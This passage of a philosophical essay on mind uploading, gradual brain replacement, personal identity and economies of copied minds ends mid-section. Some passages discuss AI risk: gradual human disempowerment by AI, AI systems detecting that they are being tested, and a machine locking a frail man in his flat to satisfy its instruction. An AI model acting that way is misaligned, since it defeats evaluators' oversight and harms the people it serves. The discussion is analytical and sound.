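3. She is conscious at the start and not at the end, so her consciousness must either vanish at a single step or fade over many.
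4. If it vanishes at a single step, one neuron makes the difference between rich experience and none. No known law of nature has a jump like that.
5. If it fades, then halfway through she might see a faint pink when she looks at a bright red shirt. She would still insist that the shirt looks bright red, and believe it, although nothing is wrong with her reasoning.
6. Both outcomes are very implausible, so the copy is probably conscious after all.

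Some patients who have gone blind insist that they can see, but Chalmers replies that their reasoning is damaged and Ruth's is not. He presents all this as a plausibility argument, not a proof.

The copy might still have different experiences from Ruth's, perhaps seeing blue where she sees red. The dancing qualia argument is meant to rule this out. If the finished copy sees blue, then two stages in the series must differ in at most a tenth of the brain but have noticeably different experiences, because ten unnoticeable changes cannot lead from red to blue. Engineers take the chips that make up that difference, install them in Ruth's head beside the neurons they match, and add a switch. Each time someone flips it, the apple on her desk changes colour for her. But the rest of her brain receives the same signals either way, so she notices nothing, even while staring at the apple. Chalmers finds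 this extremely implausible and concludes that her experience would stay the same. He admits that the argument does not rule out a very slight shift in shade.

Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, objects that if the signals reaching the front of the brain are the same, introspection could easily miss a real change. This is a good objection, because noticing is something the brain does, and in Chalmers's case the brain does nothing different. The fading argument has a similar problem, since a sceptic who distrusts what the finished copy says about its experiences has little reason to trust what a half-replaced Ruth says about hers. Rational people may well be right about their own experience most of the time, but all the evidence for that comes from people with ordinary brains.

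John Searle, who thought that consciousness comes from the particular biology of the brain, imagined how fading would feel from the inside. In a passage that Chalmers quotes, a patient goes blind as chips are put into his brain. He wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly report a red object. Chalmers answers that the patient's panic would have to take place somewhere in the brain. The remaining neurons are working as they did before, and Searle would be unlikely to accept that the panic is in the chips. This reply answers the thought experiment but not Searle's main point, which is that simulating a process does not always reproduce it. A simulated rainstorm, for example, gets nobody wet. Chalmers agrees about rain, but notes that a simulated computer really is a computer, and he thinks consciousness is like computing in this respect. A biological theorist thinks it is like wetness,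 and neither side can show independently that it is right.

*How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen, 2025) offers biological theorists a reply to steps 4 and 5. Suppose an experience is a certain pattern of activity across a whole brain, much as water is H₂O. As chips replace Ruth's neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it counts as brain activity. Her experience doesn't fade to pale pink, because a pale pink experience would be a different pattern. It doesn't stop suddenly either, because there is a long middle stretch in which it is indeterminate whether she sees bright red or nothing, just as it is indeterminate exactly how many grains make a heap.

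This view is quite hard to accept, because saying that there is no definite answer to whether Ruth, with half her neurons gone, can feel her headache is much harder than saying the same about whether forty grains are a heap. Still, Mogensen needs only to show that the view is coherent, and it seems to be. He also targets the argument that Chalmers now considers the stronger of the two, though Chalmers used to favor the dancing qualia argument.

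Neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory leads to a different objection. According to the theory, consciousness depends on how far the physical parts of a system constrain one another's past and future states as a single whole, so it depends on the physical wiring rather than the program running on it. In an ordinary computer, each component interacts with only a few others, whatever the machine is calculating. Tononi and Christof Koch therefore argued in 2015 that even a faithful simulation of a human brain on such a computer would experience next to nothing. Findlay and colleagues (2024) worked through a simple example in which a basic computer reproduced everything a four-unit network did but had a very different causal structure.

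If they are right, Ruth's survival depends on the choice of hardware. Chips in her skull wired together like neurons could keep her conscious, but a radio link to a data centre, which Chalmers treats as just another way to do the replacement, would not. The theory is much disputed, however, and more than a hundred researchers signed a letter in 2023 calling it pseudoscience. Its supporters also have to accept that Ruth could lose all experience without any change in what she says, which Chalmers finds very hard to believe.

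All of this assumes chips that do everything a neuron does, and such chips may be impossible. Mogensen mentions philosophers who suspect that only neurons, glia and the like could match what a living brain does. Chalmers replies that his principle would still be true, since it covers only exact duplicates. He is correct, but this doesn't help a patient like Ruth. Any device that surgeons put into her would be an approximation, as today's brain models are, and Chalmers's argument does not establish how good the approximation has to be.

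The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed a test in which doctors replace a small brain region that supports consciousness with a chip and ask the patient whether anything has gone missing. Doctors would learn something important if she reported a loss, but much less if she reported none, because a chip that copied the region's signals well enough would produce the same report whether or not she still had the experience. Chalmers predicts that once people have friends and relatives with partly artificial brains who behave normally, few will seriously doubt that they are conscious. He is probably right, but people would come to believe this whether or not it was true.

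### Would it be Ruth?

Even if Ruth is conscious after the replacement, she may not be the same person. Chalmers points out that an exact twin of his would have the same kind of conscious states as he does, but that if someone killed him and spared the twin, he would still be dead. Being the same person must therefore take more than having the same organisation.

On the psychological view, a person continues as long as her memories, intentions and character carry on in the right way, with each stage causing the next. On the biological view, she continues only as long as her brain or her living body does. Caitlin Lienkaemper, a neuroscientist at MIT, comes close to the biological view in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, where she says, "I am my body as much as I am my thoughts." However, she is talking more about what makes a life meaningful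 than about what survival requires.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argued that identity is not what matters in survival. Suppose surgeons move each half of Ruth's brain into a new body, and both patients wake up with her memories and character. If only one had woken, most people who accept the psychological view would say she had survived. The two patients cannot both be Ruth, since they are different people who could go on to dislike each other. But it would be very odd if she died because the second transplant also worked. Parfit concluded that she has reason to care about the psychological connection itself, which can hold with two people at once.

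The table assumes that the replaced brain or emulation is conscious and accurate.

| | Replacement over ten years | Destructive scan | Copy while the original lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological view | Ruth survives | Ruth survives, if a scan is the right kind of cause | The copy has an equal claim to her psychology, so the view needs an extra rule |
| Biological view | Ruth dies once too little living brain is left | Ruth dies | The original is Ruth |
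| Parfit's view | What matters continues | What matters continues | What matters continues in both |

The answer in the first cell of the biological row depends on which biological thing a person is. If Ruth is her living body rather than her brain, she might survive the replacement as people survive getting an artificial heart, at least until someone moved her mind out of her body and into a data centre.

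The last column is a problem for the psychological view. When technicians scan Ruth without harming her, nearly everyone says that the woman getting out of the scanner is Ruth and that the emulation is a copy. But the emulation itself is no different when the scan destroys her brain, so why would it be Ruth in that case? One reply is that a person continues as whichever later candidate is most closely related to her, so the emulation is Ruth only when there is no better candidate. This works, but it means that the emulation's identity could depend on whether a patient in another building has died.

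Chalmers thinks someone who is hopeful about uploading does better to follow Parfit and say that Ruth survives as both the original and the copy, though this leaves open which of them owns her house. Parfit accepted that if the original Ruth has a week to live and her copy is healthy, she should regard this as about as good as ordinary survival, but many patients would probably disagree.

### Does it help to go slowly?

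In his main argument that a person would survive gradual replacement, Chalmers imagines replacing 1% of Ruth's brain each month. After one month she is surely still Ruth, and the person after two months is surely the same as the person after one. The same reasoning applies to every later month, so the wholly artificial person after 100 months is also Ruth. Anyone who disagrees seems to have to say that Ruth ceases to exist in one particular month or, if the steps are made small enough, when one particular neuron is replaced.

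Someone who thinks Ruth dies can answer that survival comes in degrees. Ruth might die gradually, just as day turns into night without any particular second being the last of the day. Chalmers replies that the ordinary turnover of matter in our brains would then be killing us too. This reply is weaker than it looks, since a biological theorist can say that turnover, unlike replacement with chips, is harmless because the new molecules become part of a cell that goes on living.

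If a person would survive having their brain replaced over ten years, it is hard to see why doing it in ten hours, or ten seconds, would be fatal. At the limit, the whole brain is replaced at once, as in a destructive scan. Chalmers thinks the best way to resist this argument is to say that survival depends on the intermediate stages. A ship remains the same ship when shipwrights replace its planks one by one, but a ship built from its plans is a new one. Similarly, each new part in a gradual replacement joins a mind that is still running, which never happens in a scan.

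People tend to confuse replacing a brain slowly with keeping the person awake. Surgeons could spend ten years replacing Ruth's brain under anaesthetic, or finish in an afternoon while she chatted to them. Chalmers also argues that if one stream of consciousness runs unbroken throughout, the person at the end is the person who began, which would favour the afternoon procedure. But people wake from anaesthesia every day and nobody thinks the earlier person died, so an unbroken stream can't be necessary. The overlap between old and new parts seems more important than slowness or staying awake, and the replacement doesn't have to take years for the parts to overlap.

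Replacing Ruth's brain over years would help in a practical way, because doctors could stop if her memory or mood went wrong after the first 5%. But they could not detect a loss of consciousness that left her functioning unchanged.

Even overlap does not guarantee that there is only one Ruth. Thomas Hobbes asked what happens if someone keeps the ship's old planks and reassembles them. If technicians kept Ruth's removed neurons alive and reassembled them, there would again be two candidates for being Ruth, one with her original matter and one with her unbroken history.

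Chalmers is certain that gradual uploading is the safest kind and reasonably confident that people would survive it, but he would hesitate before a destructive scan. His preference is hard to fault, since gradual replacement does at least as well as the scan on every view in the table, but this doesn't show that either is safe.

Schneider is more doubtful, and in *Artificial You* (2019) she objects to merging with AI in general. People who look forward to a merge usually think of the mind as a pattern of information, much like a program. But enhancement changes the pattern. Suppose Ruth gets a perfect memory, then a new sense, then forms of reasoning that no human has had. Anyone who thinks Ruth is her pattern has to explain how much of it can change before she is gone, and Schneider thinks nobody has a good way to draw that line. They also have to deal with copies, because the same pattern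 can run in two places at once, which a person can't do. They could rule out copies by requiring a person to follow a continuous path through space, but then Ruth wouldn't survive being sent to a computer as data. Schneider concludes that a merge could be a kind of suicide, and that people should be humble about a question this hard.

Chalmers argues that a person probably survives if engineers overhaul their mind one component at a time, with reasonable psychological continuity between stages. Growing up is some evidence for this. A woman of fifty has little in common with the child she was at five, but nobody mourns the child as if she had died. However, growing up takes decades, in one living body, along a path that other people have already taken. If Kurzweil is right that connecting to the cloud could multiply a person's capacity thousands of times, the change might not have the kind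 of stages Chalmers has in mind. Schneider's objection is strongest against a sudden change of that size, or one that alters what Ruth cares about, and weakest against slow additions such as a better memory for names.

### What philosophers and neuroscientists think

The 2020 PhilPapers survey invited 7,685 philosophers, mostly in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 completed it. About 1,000 of them answered the question "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?" (PhilPeople, *Survey questions*). Just over 54% accepted or leaned towards "death", and 27.5% towards "survival".

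The wording does not distinguish a ten-year replacement from a scan that takes a second. "Death" could also mean either that the emulation feels nothing or that it is conscious but somebody else. When asked about a teletransporter that rebuilds people in flesh and blood from new matter, 40% of respondents chose death and 35% survival. The two questions had different groups of respondents, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that many of the pessimists object to copying itself and only some to computers.

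Philosophers' theories of personal identity strongly predict their views on survival. Chalmers reports that in the 2009 survey, 67% of those who favoured the psychological view thought people would survive teletransportation, compared with 12% of those who favoured the biological view. In 2020, 44% favoured the psychological view and 19% the biological view, yet twice as many respondents thought a person would not survive uploading as thought they would. Presumably a fair number of those who think personal identity depends on memory and character doubt that an emulation would really have them, or that it would feel anything.

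Whether memories would survive is partly a question for neuroscience. In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 33 researchers who had published on memory traces and 279 people from a computational neuroscience conference. Respondents estimated how likely it was that someone could in theory use a detailed map of an animal's preserved brain, plus recordings of brain activity from other members of its species, to build an emulation that accurately reproduced the animal's long-term memory behaviour. The median estimate was 40%, rising to 62% if the recordings came from the same animal before it died.

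Only 12% of the first group and 7% of the second responded, and one of the three authors works for a foundation devoted to cryopreservation, though the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory. The median may also obscure a split among respondents, since answers to a related question about recovering at least some memories from a preserved brain clustered around 10% and 75%. Respondents agreed more about where memories are, and 70.5% placed them mainly in the connections between neurons and the strengths of those connections. The median respondent gave even odds of a human emulation by about 2125.

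None of these questions was about consciousness or identity, but the gap between 40% and 62% is a practical reason to prefer gradual replacement. A device that recorded each of Ruth's neurons before taking over from it would collect data from her living brain, which a scan after death cannot do.

### When nothing is removed

Most of this literature is about replacing neurons, but in the doubling argument the brain remains and computing capacity is added to it. Ruth could therefore do 99% of her computing in a data centre without a chip having replaced any of her neurons.

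Ruth has survived according to the biological view, since her brain is still alive. She has probably survived according to the psychological view too, if each year's changes were modest. It is harder to say whether the program in the data centre is part of her or just something she uses.

Andy Clark and Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that things outside the head can be parts of a mind. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address, while another visitor, Inga, remembers it. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers say Otto also believed this before he looked it up, because his notebook is always with him, is easy to consult, and contains information that he once accepted and still trusts automatically.

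Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that being closely connected to a mind does not make something part of it. Robert Rupert adds that human memory has measurable quirks that notebooks lack, so it is simpler to say that Otto's mind uses a notebook. In the 2020 survey, 51% of about 950 philosophers favoured the extended mind and 37% rejected it. The case for counting Ruth's program as part of her mind is stronger than the case for Otto's notebook, because the program does some of her reasoning as well as storing facts. The case for her brother's chatbot is weaker than the notebook's, at least if he checks its answers.

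However, Clark and Chalmers were writing about beliefs and reasoning, and they allowed that conscious experience might depend only on what happens inside the head. So the data centre could do 99% of Ruth's thinking and have none of her experiences. The fading qualia argument doesn't rule this out, because it concerns parts that duplicate what conscious neurons did, and Ruth's program never duplicated any part of her brain.

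This matters most when Ruth's brain dies. She would lose only 1% of her computing, but that 1% might include her childhood memories, if nobody ever copied them, and all of her conscious experience. The program could carry on with her plans in her style, and a psychological theorist might count that as partial survival. For the kind of survival Chalmers is reasonably confident about, someone would also have to replace her original brain gradually while it still worked, however small its share of the computing had become.

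## What would push people from enhancement to mostly artificial minds?

Ruth got her first implant because she could not move, and a later one because a stroke had destroyed brain tissue. Medical reasons like these explain why people would accept some artificial parts, but not why they would keep adding them until their brains did only a small share of their thinking. A woman whose implant reliably finds forgotten names could decide to stop there. Writers who think she would go further point to the slowness of her brain, competition from other minds, and the ease of letting a capable program decide. These pressures differ widely in whom they would affect and how quickly.

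### The brain as the slow step

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out a limit on what faster hardware can do for a job when part of the job cannot use it. Suppose a fraction $b$ of the work has to pass through the living brain, and the artificial part does the rest $s$ times as fast as the brain would. The whole job then goes faster by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{b + (1-b)/s}$$

Say a report takes Ruth ten hours unaided, and a program can do all but two hours of the work, so $b$ is a fifth. Even if the program finishes its share instantly, she still needs two hours, so no artificial speed-up can make her more than five times faster.

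| Share that passes through the brain | Program 10 times faster | 100 times faster | 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |

Once her program is 100 times faster than she is, making it another ten times faster raises her overall speed only from 4.8 to 5.0 times what it used to be. If she instead hands over half of the work her brain still does, her speed rises to 9.2 times what it used to be. So the faster the program gets, the more she gains by giving it work her brain still does. Running several reports at once does not help, because each still needs two hours of her attention, so she can finish only five in a ten-hour day.

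What she gives up depends on how she spends those two hours. Suppose she spends six minutes deciding what the report is for and the rest reading drafts and checking the program's reasoning. If she hands over the reading and checking but keeps the six minutes, the brain's share falls to 1%. She loses most of her ability to tell whether the program is following her aims, but Amdahl's law doesn't force her to give up the aims themselves, because they take little time to state.

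The pressure then starts again. At close to 100 times her old speed, she could finish nearly a hundred reports in ten hours, and spending six minutes setting aims for each would fill her day. She could save more time by setting aims for a whole batch, or by letting the program infer them from her past choices. She could still stop the program or give it new aims, which is real power, like that of shareholders over a company. But she could only veto the work she looked at, which would be a small part of the total.

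However, the law applies to a fixed amount of work. Another computer scientist, John Gustafson, observed in 1988 that people with faster machines usually take on bigger problems. Ruth could have the program examine a thousand past cases instead of ten, then spend her usual two hours judging what it found. Her artificial share would grow much larger without her giving up any decisions, and her reports would get better rather than quicker. Whether she has to hand over the last fifth depends on how much speed matters in her work. A financial trader who pauses for two hours loses to one who doesn't, but a judge or a novelist usually wouldn't lose by taking that long.

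Emulation is another way round the limit. If Ruth's whole mind ran on a computer, faster hardware could speed up her judgement too, so she would not need to give that work to a different program.

### An economy of copies

Competition could push people to keep enhancing themselves even if they are content with their current abilities. In *Enhancement and Obsolescence*, Sparrow (2015) warns of an "enhanced rat race". If enhancements improve rapidly, each group of enhanced people risks losing out to the next in competition for important social goods. Children from selected embryos would be at a disadvantage because they couldn't replace their genomes as adults. People with implants could upgrade, but they might have to keep doing so just to keep their jobs.

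Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, worked out where competition might lead if companies could copy workers. ("Em" is his word for an emulation.) A company scans a skilled programmer, trains the emulation once and runs as many copies as it has hardware for. While a copy earns more than it costs to run, somebody can profit by making another. Copies multiply until the wage falls roughly to that cost. Hanson listed the components for Gizmodo, and in symbols they come to

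$$w \approx h + \frac{T}{N} + p$$

Here $h$ is the cost of renting and running the hardware, $T$ is the cost of training an em for the job, $N$ is the number of trained copies, and $p$ is whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for that kind of work. If training costs $1 million and there are a million copies, each has to earn back only $1 of that, so nearly all of the wage goes to hardware. Hanson expects almost all wages to fall within about a factor of four of the hardware cost once 1,000 scanned people compete for jobs and engineers know 1,000 useful small adjustments to an emulated mind.

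Wages that low would leave little room for anyone less productive. In Hanson's forecast, most pay goes to copies of the thousand most productive originals. These copies tend to be workaholics and perhaps work twelve hours of each day as they experience it. Most of the work is done by short-lived copies that start at the beginning of a working day and end or retire by its close, which cuts costs by a factor of two or three. He doesn't think these lives would be wretched, since ems need not feel hunger or pain and could spend their leisure in beautiful virtual places. Biological people would mostly lose their jobs and live comfortably off investments in the em economy.

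Those investments would grow very fast. Hanson explained in *Brain emulation economies* (2015) that factories can now produce machines faster than societies can produce skilled workers, so each additional machine adds less than the last. If factories could make workers as easily as machines, the economy might double every month or faster, compared with about every fifteen years now.

In this future, minds that began as human run nearly everything, but they are copies of only a thousand of the world's eight billion people. Ruth would probably not be one of the thousand. She would gain little by uploading to compete, because a copy of her would earn less than the cost of its hardware. To everyone who isn't chosen, the em economy would look a lot like replacement by AI.

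Hanson assumes competitive markets, light regulation and no global agreement to limit copying. More importantly, he assumes that brains remain too poorly understood for anyone to usefully reorganise an emulation (or "em") beyond small adjustments, which keeps ems recognisably human, and that other kinds of AI are less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive, which keeps ems in demand.

The assumption about AI now looks doubtful. AI systems already draft reports and write software for paying customers, while the best brain models are of worms and flies. Running one human emulation would take at least 10,000 of the newest chips. Even at $2 an hour per chip, that would cost $20,000 an hour. Hanson's transition begins only when an emulation costs substantially less than a human needs to live on. Hardware prices would have to fall at least a thousandfold, which would take about thirteen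 years if they halved every sixteen months, and the same cheap chips would also run AI systems.

Hanson has nevertheless become more confident. In the book he gave his analysis at least a 5% chance of proving useful. In *Why Age of Em Will Happen* he raised that to 80%, partly because he thinks the scenario stays relevant even if working ems earn only a tenth of world income. To earn that much, ems must remain the better buy for a good deal of work. Some customers would surely pay extra for a mind that was once a person, but it is hard to see why they would account for a tenth of the economy.

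The economist Bryan Caplan disputed the assumption that ems would stay much like us. He asked why employers wouldn't copy the most "robot-like" humans, meaning humble workaholics with almost no personal life (Econlib, 2016). In that case ems would differ little from other AI, and Hanson's analogies from ordinary people to ems would mostly fail. Caplan also called monthly doubling of the economy an extraordinary claim without the extraordinary evidence it needs (Econlib, 2016). He seems right about which workers employers would copy, and Hanson's own description of ems is already partly similar to his.

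Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* applies the argument about wages to AI that can do human work, not just to emulations. Technological progress might hold wages up for a while, but in the long run land and energy would be the scarce resources, and human wages could well fall below what people need to live.

If so, competition pushes people to join with AI only while the pair does better than the AI alone. An employer who hires Ruth pays for her upkeep as well as her program, so her brain has to add enough value to cover the extra cost. In chess, people working with computers beat computers playing alone for some years, but a strong player now adds little or nothing to the best programs. Similarly, employers could first reward people for merging with AI and later treat the biological part as an expense. People who lived on wages would then have a reason to shed that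 part, if they could survive it, while people with enough investments could stop working and keep their brains.

### What selection might remove

Hanson's ems keep their human personalities because nobody knows how to separate a mind into parts. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) supposes that engineers learn to isolate mental skills and connect them to parts of other uploaded minds. An upload might buy arithmetic from a specialist supplier whenever it did its accounts, then pay for better phrasing, and finally hire a module to examine its goals and run its life. Uploads who preferred to do their own thinking, like people who knit their own cardigans, would be less efficient, and over time few of them would be left.

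The parts that worked best together might not resemble a human mind at all, and there might be no consciousness anywhere in the system. Such a society could be rich and intricate yet contain nobody whose welfare mattered. In Bostrom's other scenario, the minds remain conscious, but friendship, music and play die out because endless repetitive work is what pays.

People today are not like this. They tell jokes and throw parties, and few men donate sperm at every opportunity, though doing so could give them far more children. Bostrom thinks this freedom may be temporary. Our desires evolved in other circumstances, and selection has had little time to change them because humans reproduce slowly. Some of our less practical habits may also survive because they are hard-to-fake signals of health or status. Minds that could inspect each other directly would not need such signals.

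Selection for outsourcing would act much faster on minds that can be copied. As a rough calculation, suppose 1% of minds outsource everything they can, and this lets them multiply 10% faster in each generation than the other 99%. They become the majority after 49 generations, when $1.1^n$ first exceeds 99. That takes about four years if a generation of copies lasts a month, but more than 1,200 years with human generations of 25 years. Selection would be weaker still among people with implants, because their children don't inherit the devices. Habits and business practices can spread much faster than genes, but people can also abandon them.

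Bostrom argues only that we have no good reason to trust unguided evolution to preserve what we value, and he does not predict either outcome. A skill at mathematics may work well only alongside the language skills it developed with, and human-like minds may remain the most efficient kind. He also accepts that minds who still enjoy themselves might survive as a shrinking fraction of the population, if others respect their property. He would still call this a disaster because of what the rest of the universe's resources could have been used for. Someone who cares mainly about the people who will actually exist may find it tolerable.

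As a remedy, he suggests taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds that keep worthwhile activities going. A country that did this alone would fall behind less scrupulous rivals, so he concludes that only a "singleton" could control evolution. By this he means a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, such as a democratic world government or a stable alliance.

Selection could also favour groups whose members accept being deleted. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes groups of related emulations, typically copies of one original, who are each willing to die for their shared aims. The group saves the state of one member when she is rested and alert, starts a fresh copy from it for each short task, and deletes the copy when the task is finished. Shulman thinks this could multiply productivity severalfold. A copy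 who minded being deleted would try to escape, which would disrupt the process. Where wages barely cover the cost of hardware, even a modest advantage would let the willing groups outbid everyone else for computers.

A person's view of personal identity would thus become commercially valuable. Someone who agrees with Parfit that psychological continuity is what matters in survival might see being deleted while another copy carries on as no worse than forgetting an evening. Someone who saw it as death might still accept it out of loyalty, as some soldiers do, but most people with that view would presumably refuse, and so would leave fewer copies.

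Restarting from a saved state also prevents value drift, meaning changes in what a mind cares about that it would not have endorsed beforehand. A group could therefore staff an army or police force with copies whose loyalty never changed. It might also take risks that others would not. Self-interested people would be horrified by a first strike that would destroy an enemy but also kill 90% of their own side, whereas the group could treat the loss as routine and restore its numbers afterwards. Countries that prohibited such groups would face economic and military pressure to allow them.

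Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that ordinary contracts and property rights would provide most of these gains. An em could agree, before anyone copied it, that each copy would end when it could no longer earn enough to cover its costs. Keeping values identical is also hard, because copies who learn different jobs grow apart, and going back to one saved version throws away what they have learned. He notes that in nature and in business, loyalty is much stronger in small groups than in large ones.

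Hanson is persuasive about long and skilled work, where learning matters. But a copy may learn nothing worth keeping from an hour's routine task, and Hanson expects short-lived copies to do most emulation work. He and Shulman therefore agree more than they seem to about whether emulations would accept being temporary. They disagree mainly about whether groups with shared values would grow large enough to run the world, and Shulman's case for this is weaker than his case that such groups would form.

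### Letting the program decide

People could lose control of their lives without anybody copying a mind. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need them. About 60% of US national income goes to labour, and states need citizens to pay taxes and serve in armies. States that rely on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. If AI does the work instead, companies that insist on close human oversight will lose business to companies that don't, and governments will face similar pressure from rival states. Workers and voters would gradually lose their influence, even if no AI system tried to seize power.

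A joined human looks like an exception. If the program is part of Ruth, its work is her work. She receives the wages, pays the taxes and decides what to buy, so employers and the state still depend on a person. Kulveit and colleagues list a similar possible remedy, AI delegates that represent people's interests and are fast enough to keep up with the competition.

But the same process can take place inside Ruth. She has a sensible reason each time she hands over a decision, because the program is better at it. She then gets less practice. Kulveit and colleagues describe how companies and workers stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, which makes the handover more necessary when it comes. After ten years of letting the program build her arguments, Ruth would probably do it worse than she did before the implant, so taking the job back would get harder every year. She might also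 be richer than ever. Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for a world in which people prosper while their share of economic influence shrinks, and prosperity would make the shift easy to miss in one person too.

One way to tell whether she is still in charge is to see what happens when her biological part changes its mind. Suppose she comes to dislike her employer. If the program starts looking for another job, it is working for her. If it keeps her in the job because she delegated her career to it years ago and it judges that she is better off staying, she has lost influence in the way Kulveit and colleagues fear, even though she still receives her salary.

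A person joined to an AI can therefore keep an income while losing influence over decisions. Even the income depends on who owns the artificial part. If Ruth rents her program, the supplier could raise the price until it took most of what she earned, and she would find it hard to refuse because she would have only a small part of her mind to bargain with. Kulveit and colleagues list as unsolved the question of how to distinguish AI that augments people from AI that displaces their influence. Whether Ruth's program augments her or displaces her influence could change from one year to the next, even if she got no new device.

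*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. That assumption also matters for joined minds. If AI stopped improving when it was excellent at drafting but still had poor judgment, Ruth would have good reason to keep making the judgments herself.

### Why people might stop

People do not always give in to competitive pressure. Workers in rich countries put in far fewer hours a year than workers did in 1870, although anyone who kept to the old hours could earn more. As people grew richer, they took some of the gain as leisure, and unions and laws on working time made it easier for everyone to cut their hours together. Ruth could likewise accept that she will never be more than five times faster, finish her ten-hour reports in two hours and go home.

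In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), the philosopher Nicholas Agar argues that people have good reason to stop at moderate enhancement, which raises abilities to levels within or close to what humans can already achieve. He opposes radical enhancement, which goes far beyond those levels. A more powerful ability may produce better results, but he thinks much of the value of using it lies in the activity itself and in our being able to relate to it. Spectators can imagine being a marathon runner who finishes in just over two hours, but they would care much less about a being that covered the distance in a few minutes. Agar also worries that radical enhancement would cut people off from their earlier lives and attachments. When a task needs more power, an external tool can often supply it, so on this view Ruth's brother, who uses a chatbot, has made the better choice.

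A long series of moderate steps adds up to a radical change, but Agar can answer this difficulty by measuring every step against present-day humans rather than the last upgrade. The more serious problem is that his explanation of why Ruth might regret going further won't restrain a rival who is willing to accept that regret. His position is easiest to follow when stopping means giving up some extra income, and very hard to follow when it means being unable to earn a living.

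Surveys suggest most people would want to stop early. In late 2021 the Pew Research Center asked 10,260 American adults about brain chips that would let healthy people process information much faster and more accurately. Of those surveyed, 78% would not want one. Only 13% thought widespread use would be good for society, while 56% thought it would be bad. Yet 77% favoured implants that would help paralysed people move. About six in ten said chips for healthy people would be more acceptable if users could turn the effects on and off, which suggests that part of the objection is to losing control.

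People also seem to protect some traits more than others. Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008) found that young adults were much less willing to take a pill to improve traits they considered fundamental to who they were, such as kindness, than to improve memory or alertness. This is reassuring about products that advertise a new personality, but less so about Ruth's program, which first helped her memory and later took on her judgement.

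Such preferences may weaken once other people enhance themselves. Meyer and colleagues (2023) asked Americans about ways to improve a child's chance of getting into a leading college. Asked to assume each service was free and safe, 38% said they were more likely than not to use genetic screening of embryos, compared with 68% for a test-preparation course. People were more willing to use a service when told that 90% of others in their position used it than when told that 10% did. All these answers concern hypothetical products, though, and people may behave differently when facing actual surgery or competing for an actual promotion.

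How much a reluctant majority could do to prevent the shift depends on the route. In an economy of emulations, copies of just a thousand volunteers could fill every job, even if the other eight billion people objected. People with implants cannot be copied like that, so those who refuse implants would have time to vote for limits on the technology. Legal and moral limits sometimes hold for decades. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and no one has yet credibly reported a cloned baby. But a cloned baby would give no company or army an advantage. Implants that made better traders or soldiers would be much harder to restrict because, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, the more value people lose by obeying a restriction, the greater their incentive to get round it.

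## Would minds that began as human be safer than AI built from scratch?

If competition does lead people to become mostly artificial minds, everyone else will care a great deal about what those minds want. The hope is that they would want roughly what people want, because each of them used to be a person. Developers who build an AI from scratch have to give it goals, and nobody can write down everything that people care about. Suppose Ruth's brother is frail and someone instructs a machine to keep him out of hospital. The machine could satisfy the instruction by locking him in his flat. Ruth would never do that, even though nobody gave her a rule against it, and neither would a faithful emulation of her.

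Bostrom calls this approach augmentation. *Superintelligence 14*, a reading guide to his 2014 book, summarises it as starting with a creature whose motives are already good and then making it smarter. According to the guide, brain emulations would probably have human desires, "at least at the start".

People also have long practice judging one another. A fifty-year-old candidate for scanning might have colleagues, neighbours and an ex-husband who could describe how she behaves when she is tired or thinks nobody is watching. For a new AI system, evaluators have only test results, and the system may have detected that it was being tested.

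Salamon presents the most ambitious version of the hope in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of human mental work.) She argued that emulations would be fairly familiar minds, and that if their makers were four years ahead of anyone building AGI, fast emulations could do thousands of years of research on AGI safety in that time. She did not think the world could stop at emulations, but she thought they might be a good platform for creating safe AGI.

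Fitting thousands of years of thinking into four calendar years requires a speed-up of about a thousand, which looks too optimistic. At that speed, a model that divides each simulated second into 10,000 steps would have to finish each step in a tenth of a microsecond. Thousands of chips would have to exchange signals within each step, and light travels only 30 metres in that time. With present networks, about five times normal speed is more realistic, which turns four years into twenty. A thousand copies could still do 20,000 person-years of work, but that helps less with problems that need one long chain of thought.

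Even if the lead were used well, the world would still face what Bostrom calls a second transition, from emulations to AI, which he considers ultimately the more powerful form of machine intelligence (quoted in *brain emulation*, a collection of book quotations). Starting with emulations therefore means going through two dangerous transitions instead of one. It makes the world safer only if emulations reduce the danger from AI by more than the danger they add.

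Both advantages of starting with a person are also smaller than they appear. Language models trained on vast amounts of human writing can already explain why Ruth's brother would hate being locked in, so a human mind's advantage is caring about this rather than knowing it. And people can misjudge the character of someone they know well. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer whose colleagues had known him for decades, sold secrets to Moscow for nine years and passed two polygraph tests during that time.

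### When the copy is slightly wrong

An emulation inherits a person's values only if it accurately copies whatever parts of the brain produce them. The biggest worry is again the learning rules, because a small error in them would act like a permanent dose of a drug.

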